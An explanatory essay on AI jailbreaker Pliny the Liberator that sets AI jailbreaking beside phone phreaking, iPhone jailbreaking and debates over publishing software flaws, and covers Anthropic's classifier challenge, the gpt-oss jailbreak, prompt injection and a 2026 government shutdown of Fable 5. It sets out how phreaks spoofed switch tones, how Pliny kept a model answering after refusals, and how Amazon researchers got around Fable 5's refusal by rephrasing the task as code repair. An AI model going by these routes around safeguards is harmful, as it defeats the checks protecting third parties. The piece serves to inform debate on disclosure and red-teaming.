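# Pliny the Liberator, AI jailbreaking and the older hacker traditions

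## Phone phreaking, iPhone jailbreaking and the fight over publishing flaws

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a person who has publicly broken the safeguards of new AI models since 2023, often within hours of release. These safeguards are the training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests and the separate filters, called classifiers, that block forbidden uses. An AI jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what the safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of forbidden request, and sometimes across many models. The term "jailbreak" came to AI from the iPhone, and Pliny and others have connected the practice with older kinds of hacking, going back to the phone phreaks, who whistled into telephones.

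### The telephone network

Phone phreaking meant exploring and manipulating the telephone network, often to make free calls. It flourished mainly from the 1950s to the 1980s. Radiolab's *Return Home* begins the story with Joe Engressia, a blind seven-year-old in the mid-1950s. He was idly dialling the family telephone when he heard a high tone and started whistling along.

That tone mattered because of how the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran long-distance calls. AT&T and its Bell System, known to customers as "Ma Bell", held a near-monopoly on American telephone service. Its switching offices controlled calls by sending tones to one another over the same lines that carried callers' voices, which engineers call in-band signalling. An idle long-distance line carried a steady tone of 2,600 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second). When a call took over the line, the tone stopped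 and the number followed as a series of beeps, each made of two notes played together. When the caller hung up, the tone returned. The equipment could not distinguish the phone company's tone from one a customer made at the mouthpiece, as long as the customer's was within about 30 Hz of the right pitch.

In an October 1971 Esquire article by the journalist Ron Rosenbaum, a blue-box maker he called "Al Gilbertson" explained how to exploit this. Nieman Storyboard's *Annotation Tuesday! Ron Rosenbaum and “The Secrets of the Little Blue Box”* reprints the article with Rosenbaum's later comments. In Gilbertson's example, a caller in New Orleans dials a toll-free number in Los Angeles and sends a burst of 2,600 Hz while it rings. The Los Angeles switch responds as if New Orleans had hung up, and stops ringing. When the burst ends, the switch responds as if a new call had arrived, and waits for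 digits. The caller then sends the tones for a New York number, and the switch connects the call. The accounting tape in New Orleans shows one call to a toll-free number, which nobody pays for.

The blue box was a small keypad that made the tones, but phreaks also recorded them from an electric organ onto cassettes. Phreaks who needed only the 2,600 Hz tone could use a toy whistle from a box of Cap'n Crunch cereal. John Draper, the best-known phreak, took the name Captain Crunch from the whistle.

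The tone system had been described in print, so none of this depended on stolen secrets. *Some Historical Documents*, a reading list on the history of phreaking, lists a 1949 engineering paper as the first known public description of the system, and Bell's own engineers later described the signalling in their technical journal. Gilbertson said the company had since pulled that issue from engineering libraries. By then phreaks were sharing the frequencies with one another.

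Engressia told Esquire that he wanted to work for the phone company, not to hurt it. "With me it's the pleasure of pure knowledge," he said, in a passage that *The Origins of Phreaking* (2014) quotes. Draper, too, insisted that he only wanted to learn about a system. There is no reason to doubt that many phreaks felt this way, but phreaking also involved money and politics. Gilbertson found the sense of power more exciting than the free calls, but he also described an order from a gambling syndicate's front man in Las Vegas for a thousand blue boxes at $300 each. Some phreaks saw themselves as rebels against the phone company, which most Americans could not avoid until its monopoly was broken up in 1984, according to The Village Voice's *Hackers Before There Were ‘Hackers’* (2025). In 1978, an unnamed phreak told the Bell System's own magazine that phreaks were "political people". When pressed,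 he said that he was stealing, and he admitted that there would be a problem if everyone did it.

In his article, Rosenbaum told the general public that the trick existed, roughly how it worked, and that a network of people was using it. He left out some of the tone combinations, perhaps at the request of Esquire's lawyers, so that nobody could build a blue box straight from the magazine. Steve Wozniak picked up the issue the day before he started classes at Berkeley and thought it "the most amazing article I'd ever read", according to an excerpt from Phil Lapsley's book *Exploding the Phone* on Gizmodo. He showed it to a friend, Steve Jobs, and the two found the missing codes in an engineering journal. They built and sold blue boxes years before they founded Apple.

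Draper has never forgiven the publication. "Ron should not have published that article," he told TechRadar. Rosenbaum answers that Draper practically demanded to be the centre of the story and got caught because he carried on phreaking afterwards. Software people later had similar quarrels many times, but in this case a hacker objected to publication, because publicity endangered the people who used the flaw as well as the company that had it.

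It is hard to say how much phreaking cost AT&T. Rosenbaum recalls an internal company memo that vouched for his article and put the losses at $50 million a year. The company's public figures were lower. *Fun with Dick and Jane*, a 1978 article by Gum and Oxford in the Bell System's magazine, put the previous year's losses from all toll fraud at $27 million. Most of that fraud required no electronics, because people gave false credit card numbers or charged calls to strangers. Provable losses from electronic devices were about $1 million a year, though the article added that the real total might be many times greater. A newspaper article of April 1978, *Captain Crunch’s secrets, or beating the phone system*, compared the $27 million with long-distance revenue of $18 billion, of which it was about 0.15 per cent. The memo's figure is second-hand and concerns an earlier period, so it cannot really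 be reconciled with the later ones. All these sums were small for a company of AT&T's size, but AT&T said it feared they would grow quickly if it stopped pursuing offenders.

So the Bell System made a policy of helping to prosecute blue-box users and publicising the cases. It also backed a federal law against making, possessing, selling or advertising the devices. By Gum and Oxford's count, police arrested 160 blue-box users in 1976 and courts convicted 144. Draper was arrested in May 1972, in a sweep that also caught phreaks in Seattle, San Jose and Los Angeles. He received five years' probation and went back to jail for toll fraud in 1977, TechRadar reports. The man in the 1978 interview said that he and others used to ring company engineers to report faulty circuits, and that he had offered several times to work for AT&T as a consultant, but the company turned him down each time.

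Engineering changes made the blue box useless. Phone companies first put filters on customers' lines to block the special tones. Then, as digitalforensics.ch recounts, they built new infrastructure that sent the control signals over a separate channel, so no sound a caller played into the mouthpiece could reach the controls. Gilbertson had guessed in 1971 that such a change would take twenty years and a few billion dollars, and he was right at least that it would be slow. AT&T began installing the separate channel in 1976, and older equipment stayed in service long after.

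### Publishing software flaws

Computers exposed far more people to the same problem, and people began to argue about who should hear of a flaw first. In November 1988 a program written by Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, spread by itself through several thousand machines on the early internet and brought many to a halt. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, the Computer Emergency Response Team, now known as CERT/CC. Anyone who found a flaw could report it there in confidence. CERT/CC passed the report to the software's maker and published an advisory, usually once a fix was ready.

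This is the origin of coordinated disclosure, also known as responsible disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay, the embargo. Critics objected that in the early years the embargo had no time limit, so a vendor that did not care to fix a flaw could ignore the report. CERT/CC's advisories, when they came, often said too little for an administrator to judge the danger.

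Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in 1993 for people who had lost patience with this. Its subscribers practised full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw in detail, with or without warning the vendor first, and often with working code to exploit it. A second list, Full-Disclosure, followed in 2002 for those who found Bugtraq's moderators too restrictive. CERT/CC had also changed its policy by then, announcing in 2000 that it would normally publish flaws 45 days after a report, whether or not the vendor had a fix.

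The best-known exchange on the subject took place in the autumn of 2001, after the Code Red and Nimda worms had overrun machines running Microsoft's software. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, published an essay titled "It's Time to End Information Anarchy". Culp used "information anarchy" to mean publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw without regard for how readers would use them. Culp did not object to researchers looking for flaws or to people discussing them, but argued that the instructions give attackers of modest skill what they need, while defenders need only the patch. Patches also do not protect people who have yet to install them. Microsoft had released the fix for the flaw behind Code Red about a month before the worm spread, and many administrators had not applied it.

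Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer with a widely read newsletter, replied the following month. He argued that when nobody published flaws, vendors ignored reports or denied that the flaws mattered, and sometimes threatened the people who had found them. A company bears little of the cost of an insecure product and all of the cost of repairing it, so a secret flaw tends to stay unrepaired until publication makes it embarrassing. Secrecy doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who has found the same flaw independently. Outsiders also need the details to check whether the flaw is real and whether the vendor's patch fixes it. Schneier still favoured giving vendors advance notice.

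Later evidence supports both Schneier and Culp. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that public disclosure raised the chance of a vendor releasing a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times, which supports Schneier's argument that publication gets flaws fixed. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, found that attacks on undisclosed flaws had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, which also supports Schneier. But they also found that the volume of attacks could rise by as much as five orders of magnitude once a flaw became public, which supports Culp. Much of the disagreement is about how long a vendor takes to write a patch if left alone, and how long users take to install it.

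Most of the industry settled on giving vendors a deadline to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014, gives them 90 days. This leaves the vendor time to write a fix, and the threat of publication presses it to do so. Deadlines still cause disputes. In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix. Microsoft had asked Google to wait, and complained that publishing early would harm its customers. Project Zero has since changed its policy so that if a vendor releases a fix in time, users have 30 days to install it before the technical details are published.

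Companies also began to run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws under the vendor's terms. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its browser in 1995, Google started paying for flaws in Chrome in 2010, and Microsoft, long opposed, followed in 2013. Bounties gave researchers a financial reason to report privately, and many came with a promise not to sue. But some programmes forbid researchers to publish without the company's consent, and some require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids participants to reveal what they find. A bounty with a permanent ban on publishing and no deadline gives the vendor back the power that Bugtraq's subscribers had set out to take away.

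### The iPhone

The choice looked different to iPhone jailbreakers because they did not want the flaw fixed. Jailbreaking an iPhone means removing Apple's software restrictions so that its owner can install and change what they like. A jailbreak must exploit a flaw that Apple has not yet fixed, so a jailbreaker who reports the flaw to Apple first will soon lose the jailbreak.

The first famous iPhone hack freed the phone from its carrier. Apple launched the iPhone in the United States in the summer of 2007 for use on AT&T's network only. George Hotz, a seventeen-year-old from New Jersey with a T-Mobile contract, opened one with a screwdriver and a guitar pick, soldered a wire to the chip that tied it to AT&T, and wrote a program that let it work with any carrier. According to Kushner's *Machine Politics* (2012), the hack drew nearly two million views on YouTube, and Hotz traded the phone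 in an auction for a sports car and three new iPhones. The hack was an unlock and "wasn't technically a jailbreak", in the words of Vice's *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking*, because it removed the carrier lock but left Apple's control over software in place.

Jobs, now running Apple, called it "a constant cat-and-mouse game" when reporters asked about the unlocked phone, and said it was Apple's job to keep people from breaking in. In Vice's version, he added that he wasn't sure whether Apple was the cat or the mouse. Wozniak emailed Hotz to congratulate him. "I don't think of people like that as criminals," he told Kushner. He and Jobs had once built blue boxes using an engineering journal, but they took different sides on unlocking the iPhone, which only Jobs was responsible for protecting.

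True jailbreaks followed within weeks. David Wang, a student who later joined a hacker group called the iPhone Dev Team, posted instructions with 74 steps. By October 2007, owners could jailbreak their phones just by opening a website, JailbreakMe, in the phone's browser. Cydia, an unofficial app store for jailbroken phones, opened months before Apple's own. Vice reports that it had 4.5 million weekly users by 2011. They wanted ordinary things such as copy and paste, games and a different home screen, and Apple later built many of those features into the phone.

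JailbreakMe also showed the danger of publishing a working jailbreak. With a few changes, a web page that let visitors jailbreak their own phones could take over somebody else's. Vice found no public evidence that criminals had reused a jailbreak in this way, but two former Apple employees said that hackers did it with one version of JailbreakMe, keeping the exploit but installing their own software at the last step.

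The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, and Apple argued in 2009 that jailbreaking violated this ban. It also warned the US Copyright Office that hackers with jailbroken phones might crash cellular towers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked for an exemption. In July 2010 the Librarian of Congress, who rules on such requests every three years, granted one to people who jailbreak a phone to run lawfully obtained software. Later rulings renewed the exemption and extended it to tablets.

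The exemption protects the person who jailbreaks a phone, but does not on its face protect anyone who distributes the tool, and it did not cover game consoles. Apple never sued a jailbreaker, but when Hotz published a jailbreak for Sony's PlayStation 3 in January 2011, which included code to block pirated games, Sony sued within days. A court ordered Hotz to stop distributing the details and let Sony demand the internet addresses of people who had downloaded them. By then David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, had copied the files to another site.

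Public jailbreaks became rarer mostly because of money and better security. Apple closed flaws faster than amateurs could find them, and the best amateurs took jobs, some of them at Apple. By December 2016 Luca Todesco, a nineteen-year-old in northern Italy, could jailbreak a new iPhone 7 in front of a reporter but would not release the method, which Vice said might sell for up to $1 million to brokers who buy undisclosed flaws. Keeping a flaw private is therefore not the same as responsible disclosure, because the flaw may go to a government that wants to read someone's messages rather than to the vendor.

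Researchers were still publishing flaws in full in 2026. In June the research group Paradigm Shift published the technical details of a flaw in the permanent start-up code of two generations of iPhone chip, the A12 and A13. Mendes (2026), in *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*, calls the flaw unpatchable, which means that no embargo, however long, would have led to a repair. In August a single developer, Lars Fröder, released Dopamine 3.0, a free, open-source jailbreak. It came almost a year after Apple launched iOS 26, as TechSpot reported in *A jailbreak for iOS 26 is finally here, 326 days after launch*. Its iOS 26 support covered only the first two versions of the system, and only on phones with those same older chips.

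The security firm Calif, by contrast, released neither its iPhone jailbreak tool nor the flaws behind it, according to WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026). On 16 October, at the Hexacon conference in Paris, it showed a jailbreak of the new iPhone 18 Pro that survived a restart with no computer attached, the first on current Apple hardware since iOS 9 in 2015. AI models, including some of Anthropic's, had helped with the reverse engineering and the search for errors. Calif's caution is understandable, because in its videos the attack arrives as a PDF file in a message and the victim only has to open it.

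Calif told the German news site Heise that it would not release the jailbreak to the public, according to MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert*. It had reported some of the flaws to Apple, would disclose the others soon, and said that the coming iOS 27.2 closed most of them. Yet on the day of the demonstration, Calif (2026) promised in its own post, *iPhone*, that "Everything will be released in due time." Perhaps "everything" meant an account of the flaws once they were patched, not a working tool. Apple responded with an update before the end of the month, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) reported on 4 November that a team's jailbreak had stayed in place through the update to iOS 27.2, even with Apple's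 strictest protection against spyware switched on.

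## Pliny's public jailbreaks and the comparisons drawn with older hackers, 2023 to 2025

In these years, Pliny usually told the company and the public about a jailbreak at the same time. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. By 2:29 p.m., Pliny had posted a working jailbreak on X for anyone to copy, according to VentureBeat (2024), which then interviewed Pliny by direct message. Pliny had already jailbroken models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

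Pliny puts many of the prompts in L1B3RT4S, a public collection on the code-sharing site GitHub. The name is the Latin word for liberty with digits replacing some letters. More than 10,000 users had starred the collection by August 2025, according to Gülen's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). Pliny also publishes system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. In Intelligent Machines' *AI Cricket Sorting* (2025), a podcast interview, Pliny argued that people benefit from knowing what goes on inside such influential systems.

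Pliny started BASI, a community of jailbreakers on the chat service Discord that had about 40,000 members by late 2025. VentureBeat dates its founding to May 2023. That may be too early, because Pliny said in the same article that they had begun jailbreaking only about nine months before the interview. The first members also challenged one another to leak custom GPTs, which OpenAI did not introduce until November 2023.

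BT6 is a much smaller group of 28 hackers that vets its members for skill and integrity. Pliny and John V, another pseudonymous member, discussed the group on Latent Space's podcast *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), which disguised both their voices.

### Pliny's reasons

"I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," Pliny told VentureBeat. Each jailbreak felt like a personal victory over companies with far more money and staff. Pliny also hoped people would see what the models could really do and conclude that guardrails achieve little. Jailbreaks had harmless uses, such as humour and medical analysis, and Pliny thought taking the "chains" off AI would make a future conflict between humans and sentient machines less likely. Asked about legal trouble, Pliny said most companies probably understood public red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others exploit them)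 as "a public service".

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said something similar in the spring of 2023. *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) quotes his post: "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models." But OpenAI also told Metz that it might suspend or ban users who kept pushing its models to break its rules. By May 2024, Pliny had received warnings but no bans.

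Pliny's reasons are hard to reconcile. Pliny exposes flaws as a public service, which presumably means wanting companies to repair them, but also thinks that models should be free of guardrails. In the Latent Space interview, Pliny partly resolved this conflict by separating two kinds of weakness. In paid work, Pliny looks for holes that could, for example, let an AI agent leak a customer's credit card number, and recommends repairing the software around the model before retraining the model itself. Pliny avoids contracts that would make a model more restricted. The public jailbreaks mostly attack refusals, which Pliny would rather see removed.

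Latent Space's episode notes list "security theater" among the pair's views on guardrails. One of the hosts supplied the phrase, though Pliny's position was close to it. Pliny called treating guardrails as safety "a waste of time" because an experienced attacker who meets a refusal will quickly switch to another model. A refusal does stop very little if a freely available model gives the same help, but the argument is weaker if the guarded model is well ahead of the rest, because the attacker then has no equally useful alternative.

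Pliny also demands open data. BASI accepts partnerships only if the results become public, and Pliny lent their name to a track of the HackAPrompt competition on that condition. According to Latent Space's notes, BT6 is not interested in work whose data it cannot publish. But John V said in the interview that the group was "open source up until we can't be" and would accept a ban on publishing if the alternative was no access to the newest technology.

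### Anthropic's challenge, February 2025

Pliny pressed Anthropic for open data in February 2025, when the company invited the public to attack a new set of filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how they work. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which allows a recipe for mustard, for instance, but not one for mustard gas. Its model Claude generated thousands of example requests and answers from the list, and Anthropic trained the filters on these to screen the model's inputs and outputs. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

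Over two months, 183 participants had also tried to jailbreak an earlier prototype, spending more than 3,000 hours on it for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set only this goal, since a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also have shown a worrying gap. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the company focused on universal jailbreaks because they carry the greatest risk of real-world harm.

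The public version ran from 3 to 10 February and had eight questions about chemical weapons. Pliny says they passed about four levels with an updated version of an old jailbreak. The interface then failed to show a new question, and when Pliny resubmitted the previous answer, the page accepted it repeatedly until the final level. Pliny posted a video of this. Anthropic replied that it had fixed a bug and that its servers showed no winner yet, and Pliny found their progress reset to the beginning. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* confirms that the bug let Pliny and others advance without jailbreaking the model.

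Pliny saw little reason to start again without pay, and asked whether Anthropic would publish the data it was collecting from unpaid volunteers. On 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It did not promise to publish the data, so Pliny did not compete for either prize.

Others kept trying, and according to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt, with no success until the sixth day. Four people then passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid a total of $55,000.

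Pliny was right about the interface, which Anthropic's published results do not mention. Pliny also called the automated judge unreliable, and Anthropic found that the judge had refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions overall and 10 per cent on the fourth question. But by Anthropic's count, only 0.26 per cent of all submissions would have had a different result on a second run. VentureBeat's launch-day report already included the rule requiring one jailbreak for all eight levels, though one of the podcast's hosts thought Anthropic had added it later.

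The argument over data is harder to settle. Anthropic published totals, the winners' names and a short list of the types of attack that worked, but did not release the conversations. Participants had some claim to see what their work had produced. But the conversations included detailed answers about chemical weapons and working methods for getting past filters that Anthropic hoped to use in its products. Pliny later told Latent Space that the data could come out "on delay", and that keeping it from a direct enemy was fine. That position is closer to coordinated disclosure than Pliny's reputation suggests. Pliny objected to an embargo with no end, much as Bugtraq subscribers had in the 1990s.

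Anthropic's next bounty, which ended in May 2025, was invitation-only. The company said in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it restricted entry because it wanted to answer submissions promptly.

### The gpt-oss release, August 2025

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Pliny announced a jailbreak within hours, with screenshots in which the models appeared to give instructions for making methamphetamine, petrol bombs, the nerve agent VX and malware. The screenshots are good evidence that the models had stopped refusing, though they do not show that the instructions would work.

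OpenAI had tested the models in two ways. In ordinary tests of refusals and jailbreak resistance, the company found that gpt-oss did about as well as its closed model o4-mini, but Pliny's post made that result look less reassuring. For the other test, OpenAI assumed that somebody would defeat the safeguards. It trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and its safety advisers concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. A jailbreak cannot refute that conclusion, because OpenAI had already assumed that the model's refusals would be removed.

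OpenAI also opened a $500,000 red-teaming contest at the launch and promised to publish a test dataset based on the findings, which partly matched what Pliny had asked of Anthropic. Gülen thought Pliny's public post had probably harmed their chances of a prize. The post may have made little difference, because OpenAI was looking for new risks and Pliny had used much the same approach on GPT-4o fifteen months earlier.

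That approach still worked even though it was public and OpenAI had had more than a year to study it, which counts against the idea that publishing jailbreaks gets them fixed. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that, as far as they knew, no company had ever fully patched one of their jailbreaks. But Pliny also said that Anthropic had trained heavily against the old jailbreak Pliny brought to the February challenge, and Anthropic's researchers noted that attacks of that family were not among those that succeeded against the prototype. Publication may well have helped Anthropic block the jailbreaks Pliny had published, though neither company had a fix for the whole class.

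### Who made the comparisons

The comparison with phone phreaking predates Pliny's fame. In April 2023 Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that chatbot jailbreakers belonged to a Silicon Valley tradition of breaking new tools, which dated back at least to the phreaks of the 1950s. She was referring to people such as Alex Albert, a 22-year-old student who ran a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Albert later took a job at Anthropic, just as some iPhone jailbreakers had gone to work for Apple.

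VentureBeat's reporter compared Pliny's circle with the iPhone jailbreaking scene, in which hackers raced to break each new version of Apple's software. When the reporter asked whether Pliny had jailbroken anything before AI, Pliny answered "nope!" Pliny did not bring up phreaking in that interview or the one with Latent Space, so the link with Captain Crunch and the blue box comes from other people.

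Pliny has taken mostly language and ways of organising from older hackers. In the gpt-oss post, Pliny declared OpenAI "PWNED", hacker slang for beaten or taken over, and BT6 describes itself as a white-hat hacker collective, meaning one that hacks for good ends. Pliny's appeals to freedom of information also recall the hackers' slogan "information wants to be free". The slogan comes from a remark that Stewart Brand, the publisher of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, made to Steve Wozniak at the first Hackers Conference in 1984. In the same remark, Brand said that information also wants to be expensive, because it is so valuable, and that the two tendencies fight each other.

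### Commands and data on one line

Bruce Schneier, who had answered Microsoft's Scott Culp in 2001, drew the closest comparison with the telephone network in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024). AT&T could change its control tones or try to keep them secret, but it could not prevent attacks that used them while the tones shared a line with callers' voices. A language model likewise receives its instructions and its data as a single stream of text. Schneier thinks engineers cannot yet separate the two, because a model's usefulness depends on letting what it reads change what it does.

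Schneier was writing about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that a model reads on someone else's behalf. The comparison fits that case very well, but it fits jailbreaking less well because a jailbreaker is normally the user, who is supposed to give the model instructions. No telephone customer had an honest reason to send 2,600 Hz down the line, so AT&T lost nothing by making its switches stop responding to the tone. But a chemistry student and a poisoner may type the same question, and putting the developer's rules in a separate channel would not help the model distinguish between them.

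Developers label text to show whether it comes from the developer, the user or the model itself. But the labels are in the same stream as the rest of the text, and research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison summarised in June 2026, found that models do not reliably keep the roles apart. More training will not fully solve this, according to Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*. Anthropic's classifiers are separate from the model they guard, but they resemble the filters that phone companies put on customers' lines more than the new channel that finally made the blue box useless. Schneier pointed out that a second model that screens for attacks also needs protection from them.

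Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) makes a different comparison, likening prompt injection to confidence tricks. It describes a caller who posed as a police officer and talked fast-food managers into strip-searching their employees. This seems closer to what Pliny does, because a telephone switch responded to the right tone every time, whereas Pliny describes jailbreaking as "99% intuition" and speaks of forming a bond with the model.

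### Ownership, harm and the law

Somebody who jailbreaks an iPhone changes a device they own, and the change lasts until an update removes it. In *Out of the Sandbox*, an essay on learning to jailbreak an iPod as a child in Beijing, Tianyu Fang remembers the practice as a way to find out what a device could do beyond Apple's limits. Fang worries about a future in which hardware depends on language models that its owners cannot control. ChatGPT and Claude run on their companies' computers, so a user who jailbreaks one changes their own conversation but not the model. The company can watch for the method and close the user's account.

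Open-weight models are more like the iPhone, but their developers have even less control over released copies. Apple can offer an update, whereas OpenAI cannot recall the copies of gpt-oss that people have downloaded, so no public deadline could force it to repair them. A published jailbreak for such a model also adds less danger than it might seem to, because a skilled user can instead retrain the model to stop refusing.

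Phreaking mostly cost the phone company money, and iPhone jailbreakers mainly put their own phones at risk. AI jailbreaks may put third parties at risk. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that security testers have traditionally worried about harm to the organisation whose system they attack, while people can misuse an AI model to harm others. In November 2025, Anthropic reported such a case, in which hackers had used its coding tool to run much of a cyber-attack. John V said that Pliny had publicly described the technique eleven months earlier, and complained that the company had waited for an attack before responding. The dates also fit a less flattering possibility, that the attackers had read about the idea too, and the interview doesn't settle which is right.

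The law also treats phones and hosted models differently. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption like the one that protects phone jailbreakers, so that they could test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour and share their methods. The Librarian of Congress refused that October, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the US Copyright Office. The Register agreed that the research was important, but found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, including their power to suspend accounts, and not from copyright law. An exemption would not oblige a company to keep serving someone it wanted to remove. The Register suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

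The refusal left people who test hosted models dependent on the companies' terms of service, but it did not make AI jailbreaking illegal. Anyone who had downloaded gpt-oss could experiment on their own copy without needing an account that OpenAI could close.

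## The Fable 5 shutdown and the jailbreak Pliny withheld, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to a small group of companies through Project Glasswing so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. On 9 June it released two successors that shared one underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to trusted Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went to everyone, with what Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about a sensitive subject such as hacking or biology, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

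According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company aimed to make any jailbreak either narrow or very expensive to find. It did not promise that nobody would get through. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

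### Pliny's claim and Anthropic's reply

Pliny announced a jailbreak on 10 June, the day after Fable 5 launched. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of the model's answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what Pliny said was its system prompt.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. According to Anthropic, Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly every language model, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. The confusion over which model had answered may have been an honest mistake, since Fable 5 passes sensitive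 requests to Opus 4.8.

Part of this dispute is about the word "jailbreak". In its reply to Pliny, Anthropic used the term only for attacks that defeat its core safeguards and give real help with something like a bioweapon. Three weeks later it defined jailbreaks more broadly, as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, which include training the model to refuse. By that definition Pliny probably did jailbreak Fable 5, though in a small way, and Anthropic by then described all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far as minor. Anthropic has the better case on the more important question of whether Pliny obtained anything dangerous. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* also concluded that no outside research had found a way around the model's safeguards against hacking.

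Anthropic's better-known argument, that other public models would do the same without any jailbreak, was about a finding by researchers at Amazon, not Pliny's screenshots.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first Glasswing partners. That week its researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to White House officials by phone about something else. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Jassy mentioned the finding and that the officials urged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said that other companies' models worried him too. At least five more companies called senior officials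 that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited an unspecified national security threat, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official said that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as not a serious risk and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic argued that the finding was simple and that other models could match it, and officials may have taken that as a refusal.

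At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get government approval before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. American export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, whereas software vendors usually get weeks or months to deal with a flaw.

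According to Anthropic, Axios, and Herrera and Nolan, the trigger was Amazon's private report, not Pliny's public post. However, CyberScoop says that claims from Amazon and "another cybersecurity researcher", whom it does not name, had reportedly alarmed the administration. That researcher could be Pliny. If so, the post added to the administration's concern, and Amazon's call then prompted the order.

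Amazon's report may not have been the whole cause either. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to get Mythos, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told the government it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

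### The security researchers' objections

Before the order, Anthropic had shown Amazon's paper in confidence to Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing flaws. She published her assessment, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, through Luta Security, the company she runs. Amazon's researchers had asked several models to look for security problems in open-source code with publicly known flaws and in new code where the researchers had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to do the review but agreed to repair the code. The researchers then turned its output, through several manual steps, into scripts that tested the repairs.

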